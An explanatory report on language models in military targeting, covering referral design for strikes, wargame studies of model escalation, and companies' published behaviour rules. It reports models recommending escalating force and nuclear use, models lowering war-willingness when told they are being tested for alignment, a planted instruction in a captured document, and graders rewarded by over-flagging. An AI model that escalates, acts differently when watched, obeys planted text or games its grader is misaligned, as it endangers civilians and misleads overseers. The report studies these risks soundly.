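| Reason | "The damage estimate assumes an empty building. A 19:00 drone report describes about 12 people carrying bedding inside." |
| Not known | "The folder has no later images. The report does not mention anyone leaving." |
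| Options | "Order another drone pass, change the time or weapon, cancel, or proceed." |
| If nobody answers | "The deputy commander receives this at 01:00. At 03:00 the target comes off tonight's list." |

The drone report itself should be one click away. The message doesn't recommend an option, because a recommendation would give the officer an easy answer to accept before looking at the evidence.

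A language model runs only when the platform calls it, so while a target awaits a person's approval, the platform has to store the hold and stop other tools from passing the target forward. If the model only writes "awaiting approval" in a document, the next function may send the coordinates to an aircraft anyway.

Only the warehouse should be on hold. The model can continue with the other targets, look for later images and prepare a revised damage estimate for 12 people. If a new report arrives, it should update its message to the commander instead of sending a second one.

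The commander should decide before the operation what happens if nobody answers, and the platform should apply that default. For a planned strike, silence should never count as approval. Dropping a fixed building from tonight's list usually has little downside. The default also needs a deputy and a deadline, since a referral with neither could leave a target undecided while everyone assumes somebody else is dealing with it.

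When the commander answers, the model should accept the answer and keep the drone report in the folder. If it kept asking the same question after a lawful decision, it would turn the referral into a veto. It can still openly refuse a part of the job it should not do, such as deleting the report to hide it from an investigator.

### Seconds, minutes and hours

In the warehouse case, the commander has six hours. He or she could order another drone pass at 22:30, find that the people are still inside, and move the strike to a night when the building is empty. The referral takes perhaps half an hour of staff time and might save 12 lives, so a platform that left it out would be hard to defend.

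Missile defence is at the other extreme. Suppose a radar detects a rocket 20 seconds before it will hit a base. An officer already at the screen might need 10 seconds to read a short message and respond, which leaves very little time for an interceptor to reach the rocket. If a person had to approve each interception, some of the people on the base would die. The directive allows for this with its exemption for supervised defensive weapons. A commander decides in advance where the system may fire and at what kinds of object, and an operator watches and can switch it off.

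A general-purpose assistant should have no part in those 20 seconds. Specialised software can track a rocket faster and more predictably than a model that writes text. The assistant is more useful the day before, when it can check the defence plan. It might notice that the zone in which interceptors may fire overlaps the approach to a civilian airport. It should refer the overlap to the air defence commander, who still has hours to think and redraw the zone.

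The hardest cases fall between these two. Suppose the target is a launcher parked beside a warehouse, analysts expect it to fire within ten minutes, and the model finds a report of people in the building. There is time to ask one question of the officer already directing the attack and wait perhaps a minute for a reply. If no reply comes, holding fire may let the missile kill the people it is aimed at, and striking may kill the people in the warehouse. The commander has to weigh those risks beforehand and set a rule, for example that a strike may go ahead without a reply only if the launcher is raised and the expected civilian harm is below a set limit. The model should not invent such a rule when the minute runs out.

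An enemy could also exploit the system by leaving bedding or a child's bicycle beside every launcher, if it learned that these stop an attack. This is a good reason for the model to refer the decision to an officer rather than refuse outright, because the officer can check whether the same bicycle has appeared at six sites. It is also a reason to keep the exact triggers secret from the enemy, though not from the Pentagon's testers.

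### When approval becomes a formality

An officer who gets a referral every few minutes may press "proceed" each time. The referrals could then be worse than none, because the record would show that a person considered the evidence, and that person would take the blame for a decision they had no real chance to make. A system with only a "proceed" button and a named officer might even satisfy the directive, because the test is whether the design *allows* human judgment.

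The platform could help a little by replacing "Approve?" with "Are there people in the building in the latest image?" and offering the answers "yes", "no" and "can't tell". An officer has to open the image to answer that properly. Some officers will still guess, and automation bias will lead others to repeat what the model's summary implies, so the platform should show the question before the summary.

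Limiting the queue addresses the lack of time more directly. If two officers can handle eight referrals an hour, the ninth should wait, even if that slows the campaign. Commanders may well object that a slow campaign also leads to deaths. They can add officers or accept less checking, but they should make that choice openly instead of leaving it to whoever is on duty at the end of a long shift.

The Pentagon could also classify systems by what people do with them. How an officer handles bad referrals is better evidence than how quickly they approve them, because staff may have checked a target for hours before the officer saw it, and most referrals may deserve approval. Suppose an exercise contains 500 referrals, 25 of which describe strikes that should not go ahead. An officer who stops 20 of the 25 is exercising judgment, even if they approve nearly everything else. If officers regularly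 stop only one or two, the system is selecting the targets in practice, and the Pentagon should subject it to the senior review required for autonomous weapons.

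## Crisis simulations: models that recommend too much force

A commander who approves a strike usually chooses from options that staff have drafted, and a language model can now write the first draft. The Pentagon's AI chief said Maven generated courses of action for the strikes on Iran. If that draft is biased towards force, even a careful commander may have only forceful options to choose from. Researchers have looked for this bias since 2024, mostly by having models play national leaders in simulated crises. They have found it many times, but its strength depends heavily on how they set up the test.

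### The first wargame and a simple fix

In *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues warned governments to be cautious about using language models for military and diplomatic decisions. They had run a wargame that other researchers have since built on. In each run, one model played all eight nations, choosing over 14 simulated days from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models tested moved towards more violent conflict, often suddenly. GPT-4-Base, the only one not trained on human feedback, went furthest. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that Xu and colleagues found similar behaviour in 12 newer models in 2025.

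Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, tested whether a user with no technical background could reduce the violence. They reran the wargame scenario that starts without an invasion or a cyberattack, using only Mistral-7B, a small model they expected to be hard to restrain because it had little safety training. Each action had a score, from −2 for steps such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and they averaged the scores per nation over ten runs of each version.

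They changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's word choices are, and added about 50 words to the roughly 1,800-word prompt. One addition summarised research on conflict escalation. The other two told the model to write down its private thoughts before acting, one on balancing its goals against the risk of provoking others and the other on de-escalation.

| Version | Average score | Reduction |
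|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, temperature 1.0 | 6.37 | – |
| Summary of research added | about 5.9 | 8% |
| Thoughts on balancing goals and risk | 4.61 | 28% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Thoughts on de-escalation | 2.76 | 57% |

The original version produced about six nuclear attacks across its ten runs, and the de-escalation prompt produced none. With that prompt, the conflicts still worsened over the 14 days, but the average score on the last day was 6.5 instead of 11.1. The research summary had little effect. Instructing the model to consider restraint seems to have helped more than giving it information about restraint, although ten runs of one model can't establish that.

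Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their evidence comes from one small model in one scenario, which is weak support for such a broad conclusion. The wargame also didn't measure whether the nations achieved their goals, so a prompt that made every nation give in would have scored very well. The researchers acknowledge both limits and point out that some escalation is desirable.

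Lowering the temperature also makes a model give its most likely answer more often without improving that answer. If a model's most likely recommendation in some situation is an attack, a low temperature will make it recommend the attack almost every time.

### Strikes on hospitals and power stations

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) adapted the same wargame to study targeting. Six unnamed nations fought an air war over 14 turns, and each could take three actions per turn from a menu of 30. Fifteen of the actions were strikes: five on military targets, five on civilian targets such as a hospital or a refugee camp, and five on dual-use targets such as a bridge or a power station, which serve both civilians and the military. Three models each played 30 runs, with ten set in the South China Sea, ten in Eastern Europe and ten in the Middle East.

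One measure counts strikes on purely civilian targets, which break the law of war's rule that attackers must distinguish civilian objects from military ones. Another counts dual-use strikes, which may be lawful if expected civilian harm is proportionate. To measure tolerance for harm, Drinkall assigned each civilian or dual-use strike the average casualties from three real attacks of that kind. A strike on a bridge counts as 5 casualties and a strike on a hospital as 210.

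| Measure | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | about 67% | about 33% | about 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.4 | 16.8 | 14.8 |
| Casualties per civilian or dual-use strike, turns 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, turns 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

Llama and Gemini were the only two models with a statistically clear difference in the number of civilian strikes. The region had no detectable effect on that number, but it did affect how many dual-use strikes some models chose. Gemini chose 1.8 times as many in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and Llama about 1.5 times as many in Eastern Europe. With ten runs per model in each region, the experiment could easily have missed smaller effects.

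If every nation used all its actions, a run contained 252 choices, and picking at random would have produced about 42 strikes on civilian targets. The models therefore avoided such targets most of the time, but even one deliberate attack on a refugee camp is a war crime. However, no competent staff would put a refugee camp on a list of targets, and Drinkall accepts that making half the listed options strikes may have encouraged aggression. The experiment also doesn't show which options an assistant would include if it drafted the list itself.

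The rise in harm over time matters more for a deployed assistant, because a planning conversation can also run for hours, with each request building on the last. Across the three models, the average casualty figure per strike rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones. The cause could be the model, the worsening war in the scenario, or both.

### Nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions were described in words and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The figures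 in the table are shares of the games each model played.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached tactical nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row makes GPT-5.2 look worse than it was. To imitate accidents, the game sometimes replaced a nuclear-level choice with a more violent one. This rule caused both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one and a campaign of tactical strikes in the other. Only Gemini chose all-out war.

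GPT-5.2 escalated much more in games with a deadline. It crossed the tactical nuclear threshold in all of them and won three-quarters. In open-ended games, it crossed the threshold 17 per cent of the time and never beat another model. A developer that tested it only in open-ended crises would have concluded that it was very cautious. But the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot completely separate the effect of time pressure from that of other features of those scenarios.

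In about 650 choices, the models never picked any of the eight conciliatory options, which ranged from a minimal concession to surrender. The mildest action they chose was a return to the starting line, in 6.9 per cent of choices.

The rules of the game explain some of this. The side that chose the more forceful action in a turn gained territory, and a large enough gain won the game. Some prompts also included a warning to a leader that the opportunity might not come again. A model that conceded under those rules would have been playing badly. But real planners also tell a model that it is losing or running out of time, so it still matters that models respond to this by choosing more force.

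*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested models without an opponent, turns or a way to win. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about crises that might escalate, and eight models chose from a few fixed answers to each. Varying the countries and wording, and running every prompt five times, produced about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons less than 2 per cent of the time, but chose threats 8 to 22 per cent of the time, depending on the model.

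GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so the gap between 64 per cent and less than 2 per cent needs explaining. Part of the gap arises because a model has many chances to use a weapon during a game. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, and a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use on each turn would use a weapon in about 28 per cent of 16-turn games. The rest of the gap probably comes from the opponent, the pressure and the scoring.

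For military users, the most useful finding of Jensen and colleagues is that the models' answers were unstable. On the crisis prompts, a model gave the same answer in all five runs only 43 per cent of the time. On 24 per cent of them, it chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. Consistent answers don't prove that a model is restrained, because Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model and also chose nuclear use most often.

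The models also chose to threaten or use nuclear weapons in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea, and 10 per cent when advising the United States. This difference may be partly right, since countries have different nuclear doctrines. Adding sentences that called the danger existential and mentioned a strategic nuclear strike raised the rate by 8 percentage points for DeepSeek and by 4 for GPT-5.2 and GLM. The change was not significant for the other five models.

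### Compared with people

None of these wargames included human players, so they can't show whether a model recommends more force than an officer would. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) divided 214 people with military, intelligence, government or academic backgrounds into 48 teams. In the game, the teams advised the US president on a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated similar teams in the same game, 80 times each for the main comparison.

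Of the 21 possible actions over two moves, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o also made more use of a new AI weapon for automated targeting. By the second move, that weapon had misfired and killed Chinese militia members. Among teams that had been restrained in the first move, 65 per cent of expert teams and 86 per cent of GPT-4o's now chose aggressive actions. The figure for GPT-4 was 73 per cent, and its difference from the experts was within the margin of error.

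The president's instructions asked the teams to protect American lives first, then the ships, and then to avoid a worse crisis. Oddly, GPT-3.5 fired on the Chinese vessels more often with these priorities than without them. The simulated advisers also rarely disagreed, even when the prompt stressed that they had to discuss the problem to reach an agreement. In a separate test, Lamparth and colleagues described all the advisers on a team as strict pacifists or as "aggressive sociopaths", and neither description significantly changed the team's actions. A planner who asks a model to argue both sides may therefore get two arguments that agree, though newer models probably do this better.

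More recent models have been compared only with students. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six of them with groups of graduate students in four simulations, including one on Taiwan and one on the Arctic. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, and Gemini and Claude shifted the most. So using more force as a crisis continues is partly a human habit, and Drinkall's late turns might look less alarming if compared with a human team's.

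In these comparisons, models and people often choose differently, and the models sometimes choose more force. But nobody has shown that the newest models generally choose more force than trained officers do.

### What changes outside a game

The leaders in these experiments risked nothing, and the models may well have treated them as characters in a story. It is hard to say which way this skews the results. In Touchent's *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear weapon, but all nine took part when the researcher presented the same decision as a move in an academic game. A label such as "exercise" in a platform prompt might also make a model less restrained, which is another reason to remove it when the exercise ends.

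Telling a model that it is being tested can have the opposite effect. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they would be to start a war. Each prompt described the chance of success, public support, civilian deaths, military deaths and cost as either low or high. Half of the 12,800 prompts began with a sentence telling the model that it was being tested for alignment with human values.

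That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's rating fell. It also changed which factor affected the ratings most, from the chance of success for 17 of the 20 models to civilian deaths for 12 of them. Civilian deaths became the largest factor because the chance of success and public support mattered less, while the weight of civilian deaths itself barely changed.

The percentages in all these studies therefore can't predict how often a model in Maven would recommend an attack. A more useful finding, common to all of them, is that small changes in wording can produce large changes in advice. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) found the same in a game about Greenland's sovereignty, where all eight models became more aggressive when the scenario emphasised coercion. A planner's phrase such as "before they get away" could affect a model's advice as much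 as the intelligence in the folder.

In the Greenland game, Mistral Large 3 reached the maximum score for conflict escalation while citing laws and institutions as reasons for its choices. In Payne's game, GPT-5.2 described its campaign of tactical nuclear strikes as "strictly limited to military targets". Solopova and colleagues found that all their models explained their choices mostly in terms of stability and cooperation. An officer who skims the explanation could mistake a violent proposal for a moderate one, so the draft should put the action and its likely consequences before the reasons.

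Most of the experiments also required a model to pick actions from a fixed list, whereas staff usually want several options with the advantages and risks of each. This format may make models look less nuanced than they are, since a model that would pick a strike might still describe the alternatives well. Jensen and colleagues found some support for this when they let models reject the listed answers on a sample of prompts. The models did so in 12 of 64 answers about crises and 28 of 72 on other nuclear questions, mostly by combining the options or attaching conditions, such as diplomacy backed by pressure.

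Finally, a person reads the draft. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared 236 West Point cadets with members of the public from Horowitz and Kahn's experiment on automation bias. The cadets used the advice more appropriately, apparently because of their training, though the study could not prove this. A trained officer may catch a bad recommendation but will find it harder to notice an option the draft left out.

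### What a draft for a commander should contain

In a hypothetical case, a patrol boat has shot down an unarmed surveillance drone near a disputed island. The commander wants options within two hours, and the model drafts three.

| Option | What it could achieve | Expected harm to civilians | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep watching from farther away and ask the other navy for an explanation | Shows whether the crew had orders to fire | None | The boat may shoot down another drone |
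| Send a frigate and issue a public warning | Protects later flights | None directly; about 20 fishing boats are in the area | A collision or an exchange of fire |
| Strike the boat in port | Destroys the boat | 4 to 9 casualties, from the certified estimate | Retaliation; cannot be undone |

The first row should be a **restrained option** that the commander could actually order. "Continue diplomatic efforts" would be useless because it doesn't specify an action. The row should also describe the possible consequences of restraint, which could be terrible if the target were a missile launcher about to fire. The evidence for always including such an option is suggestive. Payne's models never conceded anything, and the model in Elbaum and Panter's wargame became much less violent when it had to consider de-escalation first. Neither study tested whether commanders decide better when a draft includes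 a restrained option. But an extra row takes only a few seconds to read, so even weak evidence is enough to justify it.

**Expected harm to civilians.** Doctrine already requires trained staff to estimate collateral damage, which is a better reason for this column than any wargame. The experiments add a reason to repeat the estimate beside every option and in every later draft. Without a test warning, most of Chupilkin's models gave civilian deaths less weight than the chance of success, and Drinkall's models accepted more harm as the war went on. The model should copy the certified estimate or, if there isn't one, write "no estimate available" instead of inventing a number.

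The draft should explain who set the two-hour limit and what would happen if it passed. If the drone's operators only want an answer before their shift ends, the commander can take longer. The evidence for this advice is thin, since it comes mainly from GPT-5.2's behaviour in one study of 21 games, but most experienced staff officers would probably ask these questions anyway.

**Disagreement between runs.** The evidence for this is much stronger, since it comes from hundreds of thousands of answers by eight models, though the questions were multiple-choice. If a model recommends the strike in 40 per cent of runs and the frigate in the rest, two officers who each ask once will get conflicting advice 48 per cent of the time, and each will see only one confident answer. The platform could repeat the request, as it would to check a doubtful fact, and report the split, for example "strike in two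 runs, frigate in three". When the runs disagree, it may be better to list the options without recommending one.

A developer could also try to train a general preference for restraint into the model. If that led the model to leave out the strike, or to understate its chance of success, the commander would be relying on weakened work without knowing it. An instruction in the platform prompt to consider de-escalation is easier to inspect and change. The integrator would have to test it on the model in use, because a 57 per cent reduction in Mistral-7B is weak evidence of how ChatGPT or Grok would respond. The integrator should also tell the commander about the instruction, because otherwise the commander could mistake the model's caution for a judgement about the enemy.

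## Published rules for model behaviour: writing and training the conduct

A developer that wants a model to keep warnings attached to targets, refuse openly and refer decisions to an officer must first write those habits down and decide which takes priority when two conflict. Several companies publish character documents, which set out rules of this kind. Anthropic has a constitution for Claude. OpenAI has the Model Spec, which its *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls a "formal framework for model behavior". Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct in September 2026. The companies wrote all three for general use, so they fit a targeting cell well in some places and badly in others.

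### What the three texts ask for

Anthropic's constitution, from January 2026, is about 22,000 words long. Most of it explains reasons and relies on Claude's judgement. OpenAI organises its rules by who may change them. Microsoft's draft code of conduct was open for public comment for six weeks and is 37 pages long, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026).

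All three include a role for the integrator. Anthropic and Microsoft call it the operator, and OpenAI, confusingly, calls it the developer. The table draws on Anthropic's constitution, the October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), and, for Microsoft's draft, Hennis's account in *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (2026).

| The model should… | Anthropic | OpenAI | Microsoft (draft) |
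|---|---|---|---|
| with an integrator's instructions | follow them like a fairly trusted employer's, with less benefit of the doubt as the possible harm grows | follow them ahead of the user's, within rules that OpenAI reserves to itself | follow them ahead of the user's, within the code |
| with claims and inputs it cannot check | picture everyone who might send the same message, and choose the reply that works best across all of them | give no authority by default to instructions in files or tool outputs | do the same, including for messages from other AI systems |
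| when told to stop | accept a legitimate order, and object only openly | have no goal of avoiding shutdown | never resist, and not restart without new authorisation |
| with a task it cannot properly do | report this instead of working around a safeguard | be open about declining | fail the task if success would meaningfully violate the code |

The rule about inputs matters more in intelligence work than in an office because some of the material comes from the enemy. A captured document could contain a planted line telling any AI system to drop a certain site from its list. Under the OpenAI and Microsoft texts, the model should treat that line as part of the document's content, not as an instruction. It should treat a stamp reading "approved by legal" in an uploaded folder the same way.

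Anthropic's exercise of picturing everyone who might send a message gives different results depending on where the model is deployed. A question about how to hit a convoy could come from almost anyone on a public website, but on a classified network it probably comes from an analyst, so the model should usually answer. The exercise works only if the model has reliable information about which network it is on.

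The texts differ most on weapons. Anthropic absolutely forbids Claude to help make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons that could cause mass casualties. It also absolutely forbids helping with attacks on critical infrastructure, such as power grids, or with damaging offensive cyber operations. It sets no such ban for conventional weapons, so Claude has to weigh how likely, severe and reversible the harm is.

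Those bans, though suitable for the public, fit the military badly. A power station can be a lawful target in war, and by January 2026 Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon's platform partners allowed offensive cyber operations. A model that followed the constitution exactly would refuse work that Anthropic had agreed to support.

OpenAI lists war crimes, weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance among the harms its models should never facilitate. Most attacks in war are not war crimes, so the list leaves room for a lawful strike on a missile launcher. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development* that Microsoft's draft also bans certain actions. However, the rules Hennis describes mostly concern human control.

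Anthropic compares Claude to one of the many people whose cooperation anyone seizing power illegitimately has always needed. Just as a soldier can refuse to fire on peaceful protesters, Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help with such efforts, even if Anthropic asks. Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts or elections still constrain the people involved, and whether they are acting openly. The last test is hard to apply on a classified network, where secrecy is normal and lawful. OpenAI's rule is shorter and prohibits using its models to undermine human autonomy or participation in civic life.

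### Whether the texts cover government models

Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainline, generally available models, and Anthropic writes that some models for specialised uses "don't fully fit" it. A company spokesperson said in January 2026 that Anthropic would not necessarily train models for the US military on the same text. So the constitution, the most detailed of the three documents, may not apply to the model that ran in Maven.

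Little is publicly known about what Claude Gov's training put in its place. Besides the training to accept classified material, Anthropic mentions a better understanding of intelligence and defence documents, direct feedback from government customers, and the same safety testing as every other Claude model. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025), the changes also included work on languages. These details don't show which of the constitution's bans Anthropic relaxed. The shared safety testing is only partly reassuring, since a test designed for public use could count a good answer about munitions as a failure and would probably not check whether a summary keeps the word "school".

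OpenAI applies the Model Spec to the models behind its products, including those that other companies use through its API. It applies the Spec's list of gravest harms to every deployment, which on paper includes Maven. It is unclear whether the model used in Maven follows the rest of the Spec unchanged. Emil Michael said planners liked it better than Claude, which would be unlikely if it refused as many of the veterans' questions as the public GPT-5.2 did.

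Microsoft's code covers its own MAI family of models wherever an integrator deploys them, but not other companies' models that Microsoft uses or hosts. Since Microsoft is on the Pentagon's list partly as an infrastructure supplier, an officer could use another company's model through Microsoft's cloud without the code applying. In September, Microsoft was not yet training any model on the draft code. It planned a revised version for the end of the year, to guide models from 2027. Microsoft calls the code a "north star" and says it does not guarantee how present models perform.

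A company can also rewrite its published rules at any time. A University of Oxford commentary on the constitution and the Pentagon dispute stresses the need for "effective normative backstops" and notes growing interest in international human rights standards for AI.

### Refusing an unlawful order

Legal scholarship contains a more developed version of Anthropic's comparison with a soldier. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) restates and examines a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors that developers design AI agents to reject illegal actions, even when those actions serve the people the agents work for.

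The argument starts from the law of agency, which governs cases where one person acts for another. It developed on the assumption that agents have their own duty to obey the law and answer for breaking it. A manager who wants documents shredded before a trial has to find an employee willing to risk prison. An AI agent that simply obeys has no such duty and no fear of prison, so replacing the employee with software removes that obstacle. O'Keefe and his co-authors call such agents "AI henchmen" and worry most about governments using them, because officials and soldiers who resist illegal orders are one of the last checks on a state.

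Soldiers have a fairly narrow duty to refuse orders. Under US military law, they must presume that an order is lawful, and they risk punishment if they wrongly disobey. The presumption does not cover patently illegal orders, such as an order to commit a crime. After American troops killed hundreds of villagers at My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, Lieutenant William Calley argued that he had been following orders. A military appeals court upheld his conviction in 1973, reasoning that a person of ordinary sense and understanding would know it was unlawful to kill people in custody who were offering no resistance.

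The Pentagon could hardly object to this duty in principle, because it asked for models that serve all lawful purposes and a massacre is unlawful. The practical objections are more serious.

Even the best models in the ARMOR test got the law wrong on about one question in 20, though the material came from published manuals. At that rate, a model ruling on 1,000 targets would make about 50 mistakes, and real targets are harder than multiple-choice questions. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) adds that much of the law depends on human concepts such as intent, which lawyers cannot simply apply to software. This is also true of the law of war, where whether an attack was lawful depends largely on what the commander knew and expected at the time. A model that receives one paragraph of the file has little evidence of either.

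*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* raises the further difficulty that rules written for people may be inadequate for machines, which work much faster and at much larger scale. An officer who carelessly passes one old record breaks no obvious rule, and software that passes 700 of them in an afternoon may not either, though the result is much worse. Obeying the law is therefore too low a standard for a model in a targeting cell, even if everyone agrees on what the law is.

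People can also deceive the model into wrongly complying or wrongly refusing. A planner who wants an unlawful strike can write that the village is empty, and an enemy who learns what makes the model refuse can plant it in the reports. The risk of a court martial discourages soldiers from refusing orders frivolously. A model faces no such risk, so its developer has to train that restraint into it.

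*Superintelligence and Law* (2026) treats whether and why AI agents should obey the law as a founding question of a new field, and much of that question remains open. For a targeting assistant, though, the soldier's standard gives a workable answer. The model should refuse only when the request itself makes the crime plain and no likely missing fact would make it lawful. It should therefore refuse "Draft the order to shoot the prisoners" and "take the clinic out so that legal will pass it". It should refer a strike that may kill 12 people in a warehouse to a lawyer, who could reasonably find it lawful after seeing the full file.

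This standard would catch few crimes, because careful criminals will not disclose their plans. It would still force them to lie in writing on a system that keeps records, which would provide useful evidence later.

### Four requests in one strike

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters has 30 reports on three sites: a shed that may hold a missile launcher, a bridge, and a power station that supplies both a radar base and a town. A planner asks the model to summarise the reports, rank the sites, judge whether the expected civilian harm is acceptable, and send the strike order.

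None of the texts gives the model a reason to refuse the summary, but the summary could mislead if the integrator's template has no field for civilian use. Anthropic and OpenAI both treat a misleading omission as a form of deception, so under either text the model should mention the town anyway. Microsoft's ban on hiding information from human auditors helps less, because auditors usually review a strike after it has happened.

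The texts differ on the ranking. A model that followed Anthropic's constitution exactly would refuse to rank the power station because of the ban on attacking critical infrastructure, and it might rank the other two targets or decline the whole list. OpenAI's wording allows the ranking as long as no strike on the list would be a war crime, although the public GPT models refused so much in the veterans' test that they might well decline anyway. Under Microsoft's draft, as Hennis describes it, the answer depends on what the integrator permits.

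The texts are least useful for the judgement about civilian harm. Anthropic and OpenAI ask their models to be honest about uncertainty, which helps with the estimate, but neither has a rule for a judgement that a particular officer must make. A model could follow either text and still reply that the expected harm "seems proportionate, though this is uncertain". The planner would then have something that looks like a legal opinion, and might never ask the lawyer.

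Anthropic asks Claude to take special care before an irreversible action, and often to check with a person first. OpenAI has a similar rule. Either rule would make the model ask the planner to confirm the strike order, which gives little protection if the planner has already confirmed 40 things that night. Microsoft's draft has a better rule, borrowed from computer security, that a model with access to other systems should have only the privileges its task requires. A planning assistant does not need to transmit orders to an aircraft, so an integrator that followed this rule would not connect it to one.

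### A draft specification

For military platforms, a developer could write a much shorter text made up of a default, permissions that an integrator may grant, and limits that nobody may lift.

The default might read: "Do the work. Put each warning next to the item it concerns. Give the date and source of any fact a strike depends on. Do not present a claim you cannot check as fact. If you decline part of a task, say which part and why. If a decision could change whether force is used, refer it to the officer the platform names."

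It begins with "Do the work" because most requests on a military platform are ordinary and refusing too many does real harm. The other sentences are safe to follow in an exercise, a live operation or a logistics office, which matters because the model often cannot distinguish them.

The integrator may then grant four permissions.

1. It may open subjects that the public version avoids, such as classified documents, the effects of weapons and target nominations. The integrator knows who can log in.
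2. It may shorten answers and move the details of warnings to a linked list, provided the answer still gives their number and the most serious ones. Officers have limited time and small screens.
3. It may switch off clarifying questions in automated functions, where nobody is there to reply. The model should then return a doubtful item as unresolved instead of guessing.
4. It may let the model take listed, reversible actions without asking each time, such as moving a drone's camera, until a set hour. If analysts had to confirm every camera movement, they would pay less attention when a confirmation mattered.

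The limits apply to the integrator, the customer and the developer alike.

1. The model does not conceal evidence that people or places may be protected, and does not falsify the record of an approval. A commander cannot weigh evidence that never arrives. The model may withhold secret details from someone without clearance, but it has to show that it has withheld something.
2. It does not do worse work in secret. Users who discovered this once would have to recheck everything.
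3. It does not help with an act that the request itself shows to be plainly criminal. Soldiers have the same duty, and software should not become a way around it.
4. It does not issue an order to fire. It may draft one for a person to send. A misread report or a planted instruction could otherwise launch an attack that nobody can call back.
5. It does not resist an order to stop from anyone the platform authorises to give one, and does not restart without a new authorisation. An assistant that only prepares work can almost always stop safely.

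The last limit departs from Anthropic's constitution, which gives Anthropic the final say when its safety instructions conflict with a customer's. Anthropic has no way to give those instructions on a classified network, so someone on site has to have the authority to stop the model.

Rules like these will sometimes conflict. An officer may order the model to stop just as it is adding a report of civilians to a target folder. The model should stop, because people need to be able to rely completely on a stop order. The platform should then save the unfinished report where the officer will see it.

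The Pentagon would probably accept four of the limits easily, because lawful operations rarely need what they forbid. It would object to the limit on firing orders, which goes beyond the law, as Anthropic's terms on autonomous weapons did. The best defence of this limit is that it rests on the model's reliability. The developer should tie the limit to a particular version of the model, publish the error rates behind it, and state which results would justify dropping it. The Pentagon could read all this before buying and use specialised software wherever it wants a weapon to fire without a person's order. That may not satisfy a Secretary who wants no limits beyond the law.

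### Turning the text into behaviour

Developers have to train a model to follow the specification they publish. Anthropic has used versions of one basic training method since 2023. *Constitutional AI Alignment* quotes the company's description, in which Claude uses the constitution to write training conversations, write answers that fit the text, and rank possible answers. The paper also mentions material that teaches the model what the constitution contains.

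The earlier list of 40 sites, in which a closed school and a building with vehicles may be the same place, can serve as a training scenario. The developer has the model respond to it several times. In one response, the model merges the two entries without comment. In another it keeps both and flags the possible duplicate, and in a third it refuses to work on the list. A grading model compares the responses in pairs against the published rules, and people check a sample of its choices.

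The text clearly ranks the flagged answer highest. It also needs to rank the silent merge against the refusal, since the grader will compare those two. The draft above ranks the silent merge lower because a user can recover from an open refusal.

In a common version of the method, the developer then trains a scoring model on the grader's choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the chance that the grader prefers answer A to answer B is

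P(A preferred to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If the flagged answer scores 2 and the silent merge scores 0, the predicted chance that the grader prefers the flagged answer is about 88 per cent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the grader's actual choices. The assistant then writes new answers to many scenarios, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

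This can go wrong in ways that affect targeting. If the grader tends to score answers with flags higher, the assistant can raise its score by flagging every line, and officers will stop reading the flags. The grader may also apply civilian standards, as the judging model in the veterans' test did when it marked full answers as refusals. A grader with the same fault could reward the wrong behaviour thousands of times before anyone noticed. The developer should have people with military experience check the grader before using it.

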